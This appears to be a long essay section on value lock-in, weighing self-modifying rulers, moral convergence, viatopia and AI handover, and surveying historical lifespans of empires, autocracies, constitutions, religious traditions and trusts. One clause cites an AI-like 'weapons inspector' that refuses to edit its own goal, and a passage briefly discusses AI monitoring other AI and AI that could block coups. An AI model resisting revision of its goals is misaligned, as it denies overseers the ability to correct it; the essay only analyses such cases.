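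A ruler who keeps personal power might never change his views, but to be sure of that, he would have to make himself unable to change them.

### A conviction that nobody can revise

People can now change their beliefs and desires only crudely, through new friends, different reading, meditation or drugs. MacAskill expects that they will eventually be able to choose them precisely, which he calls strong self-modification. This would be easiest for digital minds, because engineers who understood such a mind well enough could edit its code or parameters directly. A religious zealot could make himself certain that his faith is true, and a party member could give himself a loyalty that no later event would weaken.

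Complete certainty, unlike very strong belief, is immune to evidence. Suppose a zealot is 99.9% sure of his faith and then sees evidence that is a million times more likely if the faith is false. His confidence should fall to about 0.1%. If he starts at exactly 100%, the same calculation leaves him at 100%. A ruler who gave himself this kind of certainty could understand every counterargument without changing his mind.

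A preference can also last because the person who has it wants to keep it. MacAskill's example is a person who wants to obey a religious teacher and also wants to go on having that desire. Suppose a ruler gives himself both desires, and ten years later an adviser proves that the teacher is a fraud and offers to reverse the change. The ruler may accept the proof, but like the weapons inspector that refuses to edit its own goal, he would judge the offer by his present desires and count it as a loss. A drug addict, by contrast, often wishes that the craving would go away, and may agree to treatment for that reason.

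This makes the preference hard but not impossible to undo. The teacher could order the ruler to change back. An accident could damage the preference, or the ruler could learn something that changes what he means by "obey", as in de Blanc's ontological crises. Other people could reverse the edit by force, but only if he had lost control of them.

A ruler may not want to modify himself to fix his values. MacAskill suggests that people might do it to prove their loyalty to a cause, or because their community expected it, but a ruler who had defeated every rival would have nobody to impress. Members of a ruling committee who feared betrayal by one another would have a much stronger reason to demand it, so self-modification may be more likely in an oligarchy than under a single ruler. The same technology could also remove doubt, boredom and curiosity, which are most of the reasons a ruler would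 have to delay fixing his values.

### Would rulers reach the same conclusions anyway?

If careful reflection led most minds to similar moral views, it would matter much less who gained control. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this idea in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). On the optimistic view, even a world dictator would work out what makes the future good, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. Both authors were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

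There are some reasons to think that people's moral views might converge with better information and more reflection. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many moral disputes are partly disputes about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. AI advisers could correct factual errors and point out bad reasoning. They could also run billions of simulations of what a person would conclude after millions of years of thought.

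MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that present agreement may not last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people with different goals can all favour them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter would both start by curing diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might see that as a waste.

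People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences in their views could grow as they do more. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in directions one degree apart will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but nearly two miles apart after 100 miles. Some of today's moral agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

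It is still disputed whether better information and reasoning would be enough. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines a fundamental moral disagreement as one that would persist among people who are rational, willing to change their minds and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Many philosophers think such disagreements, if they exist, refute moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

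MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's moral views would converge, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist, they may well seem alien to most people, and a ruler who learned them might feel no desire to act on them. If moral beliefs always motivate, a ruler who liked his present aims would have a reason to avoid learning the facts. If there are no such facts, nothing guarantees that different people would reach the same views on reflection. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

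Great wealth might not make rulers more altruistic either. The world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, so a 5% return would give them $800 billion a year to spend without touching their capital. They give away only about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that.

Rulers in particular can avoid reflection. Politicians already choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. A ruler could use AI advisers the same way, or let them question everything except his religion. He would also not have to answer any critics. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill said that people tend to improve their values through dealing with others, and Wiblin added that this works best between equals. MacAskill also thinks that the people who reach supreme power are worse than average to begin with, and gave Stalin,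 Hitler and Mao as examples.

Goldstein and Salib answer the worry about avoiding moral truth by arguing that avoidance makes it harder to win followers. A visionary who retreats to the desert to escape unwelcome arguments may die there without any, because winning converts requires talking to people who might convert him. If open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, moral progress should win in the end. This is a good argument about a society with many competing groups, but it doesn't apply to a dominant institution, which has no competitors to lose followers to.

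Convergence therefore seems to offer the least protection against rulers who would fix their values early. The rulers most likely to reach a common view are those who reflect for a long time and listen to critics, and they are also the least likely to fix their values early.

### Fixing some things to keep the rest open

Perhaps society should not leave the choice to a ruler's character. MacAskill describes a lock-in paradox in a passage of *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. A society that fixed nothing would leave its future to competition between cultures, and the most militarily powerful ideologies might suppress all the others. To prevent that, people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free speech or a limit on any one country's population.

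MacAskill would ideally use this protected openness for the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes a broader aim, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares it to a teenager who has no career in mind but gets a good education. A viatopia would keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

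Hanson fears central power here too, because a body able to enforce centuries of reflection could also freeze everyone's values. He doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he thinks enforced reflection would bring little benefit. He also suspects that many supporters of such controls believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose a fair competition. He does not accuse MacAskill of this, but says MacAskill never considers how dangerous the controls could be.

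The danger seems real, though MacAskill now discusses it at length. He told Wiblin that he strongly favours distributing power, and that there is a "huge tension" between that and an international project to build superintelligence. He argues that a group of democracies would be safer than one. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five did would be about 0.03%. The true figure would be higher, because a shared crisis could make several authoritarian at once. A group is also safer only if no single authoritarian member can overpower the rest.

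Goldstein and Salib would rather rely on markets and democracy. They imagine a virtuous group whose plan to seize power has a 20% chance of success and would produce a future worth 50% of the best possible if it succeeded. The plan's expected value is 10%, while ordinary liberal institutions would reliably produce a future worth 45%. MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome, so only the coup has any chance of reaching it, despite the coup's lower expected value. The example gives good reason not to treat a threshold as a target, but MacAskill could accept that and still want most of what he lists under viatopia.

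Their objection to the long reflection is harder to answer. At 3% annual growth, the economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to finish thinking before the world changed beyond recognition would have to stop this growth, which would take illiberal force. If the reflection is instead just the debate that free societies already have, it is unclear what its supporters want to add.

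But Goldstein and Salib can't avoid the paradox entirely. They worry that people could create huge numbers of AI voters who share their makers' opinions, so that whoever bought the most computing power would win elections. Possible remedies include capping AI systems' total share of the vote and limiting how fast they may reproduce. They say many such rules would probably have to go into a constitution, beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. Putting them there would be a small lock-in to prevent a larger one. Goldstein and Salib disagree with MacAskill mainly about how much to fix and whether enforcing it requires a new central power.

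### Giving the safeguards to AI

Whoever enforces these rules could also break them. If a country's military AI obeys the president, the president can use it to seize power. If three officials have to approve every order, the three can conspire. One way to prevent this is to train the AI to be loyal to democracy and to refuse any order to overthrow an elected government. Human soldiers provided that check in Moscow in 1991. Voters could still change almost any law, but the AI would ultimately decide what counts as a coup, and it might block a constitutional change that most citizens wanted.

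AI systems could have larger constitutional roles too. An AI could stand for president, or each citizen could have an AI delegate that voted as the citizen would with more time and knowledge. The citizen could overrule the delegate. Critics call the general idea of putting AI in charge "handoverism". According to *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike rejects it, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Barak concedes that this will fail on the present path. The post concludes that AI companies have no better plan than a handover, and it identifies only one better alternative, which is not to build superintelligence.

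In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supports giving AI most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. The AI's values would change as it reflected, so it would not enforce today's values. This would fix a procedure and leave the rules open, as in the embryo example. If moral reflection tends towards the same conclusions wherever it starts, the details of the design would matter little. Otherwise, the engineers who decide how the AI should weigh intuitions against arguments would settle much of the future, perhaps without knowing what they were choosing.

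## History: how long states, rulers and constitutions have lasted

No ruler has yet had an AI police force, so we can't test MacAskill's scheme directly against history. But historical records show how often ordinary governments end, and therefore how much lower that rate would have to be for a government to last for millennia. Researchers have measured the lifespans of empires, premodern states, modern dictatorships and written constitutions. They define an ending in different ways, which greatly affects their results.

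### Empires and premodern states

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, which means that an empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had lasted 20.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years, defining an empire as any state that imposes its laws on one or more subordinate states. Their average lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210, and an exponential curve again fitted well. If every empire had a constant 1-in-298 chance of ending each year, about 3.5% would last a thousand years, or about six of the 168. Ciliberti names five that did. The Pandyan dynasty in south India and Elam in Iran each lasted around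 2,000 years, and the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire and the Republic of Venice each lasted just over a thousand. At the same rate, probably none of the 168 would reach 2,000 years, so either a few empires were much safer than average or historians have overstated how long these two lasted.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found instead that the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then stayed roughly constant. It used survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the result held in both databases the study used, one of 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE and another of 291 political units. People's risk of dying also rises with age, but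 it keeps doubling every six or seven years instead of levelling off.

The 324 states come from a dataset that Kemp (2024) describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on a territory's population and coercively extract resources from it. He dates a state's end to roughly when its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. Endings therefore include total collapse, Rome's change from republic to empire, and a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, warns that not every ending in the data was a collapse or a disaster.

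### Dictatorships, emperors and constitutions

Modern autocracies have lasted for much less time than ancient empires did. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The paper defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. A regime ends when those rules change, even if another dictatorship follows. By this definition, Egypt's regime survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. Iran's regime ended in the 1979 revolution, when clerics took over from the Shah.

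The dataset covers 280 regimes over 4,587 country-years. If all the regimes had ended by 2010, they would have ended at an average rate of 6.1% per year. Some were still in power, so the true rate was lower.

The reigns of Chinese emperors were also short. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood describes work with two colleagues on emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Half of all reigns ended within ten years, and the chance of a reign ending in a given year stayed the same however long the emperor had already ruled.

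Written constitutions have lasted only a little longer than this. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton collected 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006 for *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007). They count a constitution as ended when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. They estimate that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% reach age 50. Average lifespans range from 32 years in Western Europe to about 10 in Africa, and they have not increased over the last two centuries. Sweden's constitution lasted 165 years before a new one replaced it in 1974. The United States constitution, which took effect in 1789, is the oldest in the world, Elkins told the University of Illinois news bureau.

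### The yearly rates

If the yearly rate of ending is constant, it equals 1 divided by the average lifespan, or about 0.69 divided by the time by which half the group has ended. The last column shows how many times lower each historical rate would have to be to reach 0.07%, which gives an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

| What ended | Lifespan | Yearly rate | Reduction needed for an even chance of 1,000 years |
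|---|---|---|---|
| Empires (Ciliberti) | average 298 years | 0.34% | 5 times |
| Empires to 600 CE (Arbesman) | average about 220 years | 0.45% | 7 times |
| Premodern states (Scheffer and colleagues) | average about 200 years | 0.5% | 7 times |
| Constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | half end by age 18 | 3.8% | 55 times |
| Autocratic regimes (Geddes and colleagues) | at most 280 endings in 4,587 years | up to 6.1% | up to 88 times |
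| Reigns of Chinese emperors (Haywood) | half end within 10 years | 6.7% | 97 times |

An even chance of lasting ten thousand years would require each reduction to be ten times larger. The figure for premodern states is an average over their whole lives. Young states faced less risk than this average, so older ones must have faced more, and a state that had already reached its 200th year would have needed a more than sevenfold reduction.

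The gap looks manageable for empires but enormous for autocracies, which are the closer comparison for a person or small group that seizes a modern state. But many of the regimes in that sample ruled poor countries. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) found in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* that low income and slow growth make a regime more likely to break down, so a rich autocracy should start from a lower rate than 6.1%.

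### Do governments get safer with age?

MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity requires the yearly risk to keep falling as a regime gets older. Empires don't support this, since their risk stayed constant, and premodern states count against it, since theirs rose. The two results may differ because of the point from which age is measured. Ciliberti found that the average empire was already about two-thirds of its maximum size at its official beginning, so many empires may have got through their safest years before they were counted as empires. Ciliberti also points out that the data are compatible with a constant rate but don't prove that it was exactly constant.

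Scheffer and his colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of resilience, and suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions as possible causes. Hanson's theory of decay would also predict a rise, but not that it would stop after two centuries. There is little direct evidence for lost resilience. One example is the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. Scheffer calls the indications strong in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), a report from his university, but the report adds that the few examples are not irrefutable evidence and that most premodern states left no such data.

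Constitutions are the only group here whose risk of ending eventually fell with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes a later estimate by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in which the risk peaks at 27 deaths per thousand at age 15 and falls to 20 per thousand by age 50. Both rates are below the average implied by the constitutions' typical lifespan, so the direction is more informative than the exact levels. The rate fell by about a quarter in 35 years, while escape velocity would require it to halve repeatedly.

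Even this modest fall may be an effect of survivorship. Suppose half of all constitutions are fragile, with a 5% chance of ending each year, and the other half are sturdy, with a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 3%. After fifty years most of the fragile ones have ended, and the average risk among the survivors is about 1.5%. The risk has halved even though no constitution has become safer. We could therefore be fairly confident that a constitution that had lasted fifty years was sturdy, but we couldn't conclude that another fifty years would make it sturdier.

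Missing records might explain the rising risk among premodern states, though survivorship can't, because it pushes the average risk down. A kingdom that lasted six years in 1500 BCE probably left little for archaeologists to find. If many such states are missing, young states will look safer in the data than they really were, and the risk will seem to rise with age when it doesn't. Kemp also left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. These included Elam and the Venetian Empire, two of the longest-lived cases in Ciliberti's list.

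### When is it still the same state?

Lifespans also depend on where historians draw the line between one state and the next. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one entity in his data, though he names them separately in his list of the longest-lived empires, and he counts every Chinese dynasty as a new empire. If he had treated China as he treated Rome, its imperial throne would have lasted more than 2,100 years and been among the longest-lived institutions in the sample. The end of Byzantium can also be dated to either 1204, when Crusaders partitioned Constantinople, or 1453, when the Turks conquered it. The choice changes its lifespan by 249 years, which is longer than the average state lasted.

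The same problem affects recent regimes, whose dates nobody disputes. Geddes and her colleagues count the rule of Iran's two Pahlavi shahs, from 1925 to 1979, as one regime. Djuve and her colleagues count three, with breaks at the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. They argue that Iran had an elected prime minister with real power before the coup and a personal monarchy after it. Over the same countries and years, Geddes's team counts 487 autocratic and democratic regimes, while Djuve's counts 925. Using the higher count would nearly double the yearly rate.

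Even if these choices are made leniently, an ordinary state is unlikely to last for millennia. Suppose half of the endings among premodern states were only changes of ruling family, and a historian ignored them all. The yearly rate of endings would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%, which is still between three and four times too high for an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

A state's lifespan may overstate how long its values lasted. Roman emperors persecuted Christians for long periods and later made Christianity the official religion, but the empire is counted as the same state throughout. Elkins and his colleagues point out that the constitution Augusto Pinochet commissioned in Chile outlived his dictatorship, though with large amendments. They also give an opposite case, the Dominican Republic, where the government had stayed authoritarian through 29 constitutions since 1844.

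Constitutions are the clearest example of something that can survive by changing. Elkins and his colleagues estimated how easy each constitution was to amend. One that was much easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was much harder, which means their chances of ending in a given year were about 0.7% and 4%. A founder who wants a constitution to last should therefore let later generations amend it, but he would then lose some of the content he wanted to preserve. This correlation comes from human governments, where a frustrated president can throw the constitution away, and it may not hold for a text that nobody has the power to discard.

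### What ended them

AI would help a ruler most if it removed the causes of most endings. For premodern states, these datasets don't show what share of endings was due to conquest, coups, revolts or disputed successions. Kemp notes that MOROS still lacks information on the causes of endings. *The vulnerability of aging states* describes conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts as the immediate causes that are easiest to spot.

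Ciliberti tried to infer why empires fell from changes in their size, which he measured by the number of modern countries they covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew, stayed near their maximum size, and then collapsed without visible decline. Those that lasted longer shrank during roughly the last fifth of their lives. He concludes that large empires more often fell to rare shocks such as a massive invasion, a climate crisis or a natural disaster. The inference is weak, because a civil war or a palace coup can also destroy an empire that is still large.

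The evidence for modern regimes is better. Djuve and colleagues recorded how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016. The two most common ways were coups and changes guided by the people already in power, such as an autocrat allowing free elections or an elected president seizing extra powers.

A loyal automated army might prevent coups, but it would not prevent changes that the ruler wanted. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and introduced one that gave him more power and more time in office. An army that obeyed him rather than the constitution would have made this easier. Elkins and his colleagues think that ambitious leaders like Vargas are the main threat to constitutions, especially during a war or other crisis.

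It is also unclear whether removing one cause of collapse would save the states that it would have ended. If conquest, revolt and drought are separate dangers, a state that can never be conquered permanently avoids that part of the risk. But the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, who worked on the study of premodern states, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that outside shocks are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. If he is right, a weakened state that escapes conquest may fall to the next drought instead. Protection from rivals would then delay a state's end, but it would lower the long-run risk much less than one would expect from the number of past conquests.

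### How much of the risk AI would have to remove

The historical rates clearly show that wanting to last forever is not enough. They also make it very unlikely that a ruler could make an ordinary government last a thousand years by running it unusually well. Scheffer told the magazine Resource that different constitutional forms had very similar chances of survival, so there is no sign that any premodern design solved the problem.

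But all of these governments had rivals, mortal rulers and human staff. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimated that over 5,000 years the effective number of separate political entities fell from close to a million to 24, measured by area. (An effective number gives large entities more weight than small ones.) This number has never come close to one, so the record contains no dominant institutions, and we can't tell from it how long one would last.

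Given these rates, AI would have to remove about four-fifths of the risk for empires, and about 99% for autocracies, to bring the rate down to 0.07%. Suppose invasions, coups and revolts made up 90% of the danger to an autocracy with the 6.1% rate, and AI eliminated them all. The remaining rate of 0.6% would give the regime an even chance of lasting a little over 110 years, which is very long for a dictatorship but far short of a millennium. Whether lock-in is possible therefore depends less on the familiar dangers than on the small ones left over. There is little historical evidence about those, because other dangers usually ended regimes first.

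### Succession and ageing

*AGI and Lock-in* reports Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. That estimate is about how long a person stays in power, while Caplan's argument about succession in the Soviet Union and China is about what happens to an ideology when a regime outlives its leader. Regimes often do outlive their leaders. Geddes and her colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, so in the other 55% or so the same group stayed in power under somebody new. A successor like Nikita Khrushchev, who denounced Stalin in 1956, could then change the direction of the state without any dataset recording an ending.

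A simple calculation shows why Sandberg's number is so small. Suppose a dictator has a 6% chance each year of losing power for reasons other than age, and old age kills him after 25 years in office if he is still in power. He will rule for about 13 years on average. If he never ages, the average rises only to about 17 years, because somebody will probably overthrow him anyway. Similarly, Chinese emperors' reigns didn't become more likely to end as the years passed, which suggests that ageing wasn't the main reason they ended.

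Now suppose AI cuts the other risks to 0.1% per year. The same dictator would then rule for just under 25 years on average if he ages, and for a thousand if he doesn't. Ending ageing adds almost nothing to an insecure ruler's time in power, so Sandberg's estimate is a good reason to doubt that longer lives alone would entrench today's dictators. But it is very little help in predicting how long a ruler would last if he had already dealt with his enemies.

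### Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan

*AGI and Lock-in* uses Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Tokugawa Japan as examples of foreign influence, but each ended in a different way, and only Germany fell to an invasion.

Hitler's regime lasted twelve years, about average for a modern autocracy. If 6.1% of autocracies ended each year, half would end within 11 years. The regime fell because foreign armies overran Germany, not because its own people stopped obeying. Army officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, but the plot failed and the state kept fighting. Germany faced those armies because it was trying to dominate its neighbours, which united much stronger powers against it. The case is therefore better evidence about the danger of trying to become dominant than about how long dominance would last.

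The Soviet Union lasted from 1922 to 1991. At the 6.1% rate, only about one autocracy in 80 would survive for 69 years. It collapsed without a foreign invasion, while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Caplan's explanation is that party members lost faith in their own system, which fits the events: leaders chose reform, and soldiers refused to save the old order by force. Economic decline and nationalism in the Soviet republics also mattered. China's Communist Party abandoned much of its economic doctrine and kept power, so a regime can survive a loss of belief if its leaders are still willing to use force.

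Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns comes closest to a society that kept itself stable by shutting out the world. The dynasty ruled from 1603 to 1868, and from the 1630s it allowed only a small, tightly controlled trade with foreigners. Japan also gave up guns, which a country surrounded by hostile neighbours could hardly have done. The length of the dynasty's rule alone is weak evidence that isolation works, because about 41% of empires would last at least 265 years if they ended at the average rate.

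While Japan was isolated, other countries kept developing ships and weapons. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 weakened the shogun's authority and gave his domestic rivals, the lords and samurai of a few powerful domains, a cause and a reason to acquire modern weapons. Within fifteen years these rivals, not the Americans, overthrew the shogunate. Isolation had protected it only while no outside power was both able and willing to break in, which the shogun had never been able to control.

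## History: traditions and legal devices meant to outlast their founders

Values can outlive the states that adopt them. No Chinese dynasty since 221 BC has lasted much more than four centuries, but people studied the sayings of Confucius under nearly all of them. Someone who wants to fix values for millennia might therefore learn more from Confucianism or the Catholic Church than from any empire, though it is hard to say exactly what has lasted.

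### Confucianism

Confucius died in 479 BC after a mostly unsuccessful career as an adviser to rulers. He taught that a good society depends on people fulfilling their roles as parents, children, rulers and subjects. His followers formed one of the Hundred Schools. The video series A Happier World describes two of their rivals: the Mohists, who thought people should care about others as much as themselves, and the Legalists, who wanted a powerful state and heavy punishments.

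Qin, which eventually defeated the other warring states, governed by Legalist principles, and in 213 BC its emperor ordered people to hand over their copies of the Confucian classics for burning. But some scholars had hidden or memorised the texts, and they were still alive when the dynasty fell seven years later. The Han dynasty lifted the ban in 191 BC, and in 136 BC it reserved the state's official teaching posts for experts in five Confucian classics.

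The Confucian classics remained part of an official's education for most of two thousand years. A Happier World calls the later popularity of Confucianism "a great example of value lock-in", but it oversimplifies when it claims that every dynasty embraced Confucianism until 1912. Several emperors preferred Buddhism or Daoism, and the Tang ruling family claimed descent from Daoism's legendary founder.

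Interpretations of the Confucian classics changed a great deal. Han scholars added the theory that floods and eclipses were warnings to bad rulers. In the twelfth century, more than sixteen centuries after Confucius, Zhu Xi answered Buddhism with a new account of the universe and shifted attention from the five classics to four shorter books. The court banned his teaching in the 1190s, but in 1313 a Mongol emperor made his commentaries the standard for the civil service examinations, and they remained the standard until 1905. Moral rules changed too. Widows often remarried under the Han, whereas the Ming and Qing governments publicly honoured widows who refused to.

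Rulers also tried to edit the texts. Mencius, the most important early follower of Confucius, wrote that a king who abuses his people loses the right to rule. The first Ming emperor disliked this so much that in 1394 his scholars produced an edition that left out about 85 passages. The full text was back in official use about twenty years later. The emperor controlled the examinations, but too many other copies of the book existed for the cuts to last.

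Respect for education, part of the culture around Confucianism, seems to have survived in China among people who no longer study the classics. *Persistence* (Voth, 2020), a survey of research on the long-term effects of history, describes a study of the old examination system by Kung and colleagues. The study found that places where more men once passed the highest examination have better-educated populations today, despite civil war and the Communist takeover.

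The success of Confucianism is weak evidence that a founder can arrange for his values to last. Nobody in 300 BC could have known which school would win, and the Mohists had faded away as an organised school by early Han times. Confucius had almost no power, while the Qin emperor had more than anyone in China before him. Later dynasties kept the emperor's standard script and much of his system of administration but officially rejected his ideology. Confucius became influential because later rulers found his teaching useful and could adapt it to their needs.

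### The Catholic Church

The Catholic Church gives a better test of deliberate preservation, because it is a single organisation that claims the authority to settle what its teaching means. It has had bishops in Rome since at least the second century, and Catholics still recite a creed from the fourth. (Even the creed has changed slightly. The Western church added the words "and the Son", which helped to divide it from the East.)

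The Catholic Church's teaching on lending money shows how a rule can lose its effect without anyone repealing it. In 1179 a church council refused communion and Christian burial to open usurers, which then meant people who charged any interest on a loan. Another council, in 1311–12, declared it heresy to insist that usury was not a sin. But theologians came to accept that lenders could ask for compensation if a loan cost them something. A merchant who lent 100 florins for a year, and so missed a trading profit of 7 florins, could ask for 107 back. As commerce grew, more lenders could point to a missed profit. In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV still condemned charging for the loan itself but allowed payment on other grounds. By the 1830s Rome was telling confessors not to trouble people who charged the legal rate of interest, and the church's 1917 legal code openly allowed the practice.

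The Catholic Church became stricter on slavery over time. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to enslave non-Christians permanently. Paul III condemned the enslavement of American Indians in 1537, and Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839. In 1866 the Vatican office responsible for doctrine still held that slavery in itself did not violate natural law. The Second Vatican Council listed slavery among practices that dishonour God in 1965.

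Catholic theologians usually call such changes development, meaning that later generations understand the original teaching better. Whatever the right name, someone who knew the rule on usury in 1312 could not have used it to predict modern Catholic practice. The creed was far more predictable, perhaps because economic change gave Catholics less reason to revise beliefs about God than rules about money.

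Preserving the exact words doesn't preserve their meaning either. Indian priests have passed on the hymns of the Rigveda by memory for about three thousand years, and the text has changed very little. In one method, the reciter says the first three words in the order 1-2, 2-1, 1-2-3, 3-2-1, 1-2-3, then moves along by one word and repeats the pattern, which makes mistakes easy to hear. But by roughly the fifth century BC, the scholar Yaska was explaining words that people no longer understood, and he reported another scholar's opinion that the hymns had no meaning.

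### Constitutional clauses that forbid amendment

Written constitutions are usually short-lived, so most clauses meant to last forever are tested only briefly. Germany's "eternity clause", Article 79(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, has been in force since 1949. The drafters had seen Hitler dismantle the previous constitution largely by legal means, so they prohibited any amendment that affects human dignity, the basic principles of a democratic and social federal state, the division of the country into states, or the states' participation in making laws.

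Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decides what the eternity clause covers. In 1970 it considered an amendment that let the government secretly intercept letters and telephone calls, and that replaced court review with review by a body parliament appointed. Five judges upheld the amendment, and three argued that it violated the clause. All eight accepted that nobody could change the clause, but they disagreed about what it meant.

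Values can drift as new judges replace old ones. In 1957 Germany's constitutional court found no conflict between the Basic Law and a law that punished sex between men. Same-sex couples have been able to marry since 2017, though the article on human dignity still has its original wording. Article 146 also provides a possible way out, because under it the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt another constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the "eternal" principles.

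A similar clause failed in France, where an 1884 amendment prohibited any proposal to abolish the republic. In July 1940, after Germany defeated the French army, parliament voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain write a new constitution, and he replaced the republic with a dictatorship.

### The American founders

In his path-dependence essay for Forethought, MacAskill says that the American founders' liberal values have persisted "in modified but recognisable form" for more than 250 years.

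Amendment and reinterpretation have changed the US Constitution greatly. The original text barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot, and an amendment adopted in 1865 abolished slavery instead. The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that racial segregation was compatible with equal protection of the laws, and in 1954 that segregated schools were not, although the wording of the equal protection clause had not changed.

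The founders did not share one set of values. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The founders mainly passed on a framework of elections, divided powers and rights, and a vocabulary that both slaveholders and abolitionists could use. MacAskill's phrase is accurate, but so loose that it could also describe Zhu Xi's relationship to Confucius. This kind of influence is enough for what MacAskill calls persistent path-dependence, but it falls well short of showing that a founder's particular opinions can be made permanent.

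### Trusts and endowments

Founders can also use private wealth to bind the future. English law and the systems descended from it have traditionally limited how long a dead owner can control property, but they exempt charitable trusts, which can last forever. Trustees carry out the founder's instructions, and courts settle disputes about their meaning. If the purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can redirect the money to a similar one. Lawyers call this doctrine *cy-près*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

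Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to campaign against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. Slavery ended while the courts were still considering his will. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money towards educating freed slaves and helping poor Black people in and around Boston, uses Jackson would probably have approved of.

Stephen Girard, who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school in Philadelphia for poor white orphan boys. The trust survived, and his instructions were clear enough that the school could have kept following them. But the law stopped allowing the school to exclude Black pupils, and after years of litigation the courts made it admit them in 1968. It admitted girls in 1984.

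Sometimes a fund survives but its original purpose gradually becomes impractical. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to lend at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. He calculated that at that rate each fund would grow to £131,000 in a century. Both funds lasted the full 200 years he had planned. But apprenticeships declined, so fewer people qualified for the loans, and the managers had to find other uses for the money.

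Islamic law has an equivalent called the *waqf*. The founder permanently gives up property, such as a shop or a farm, and its income goes to a mosque, a school, a soup kitchen or the founder's own descendants. An administrator runs the endowment under a judge's supervision. According to a maxim Islamic jurists use to interpret endowments, the founder's conditions have the same force as the words of the divine lawgiver.

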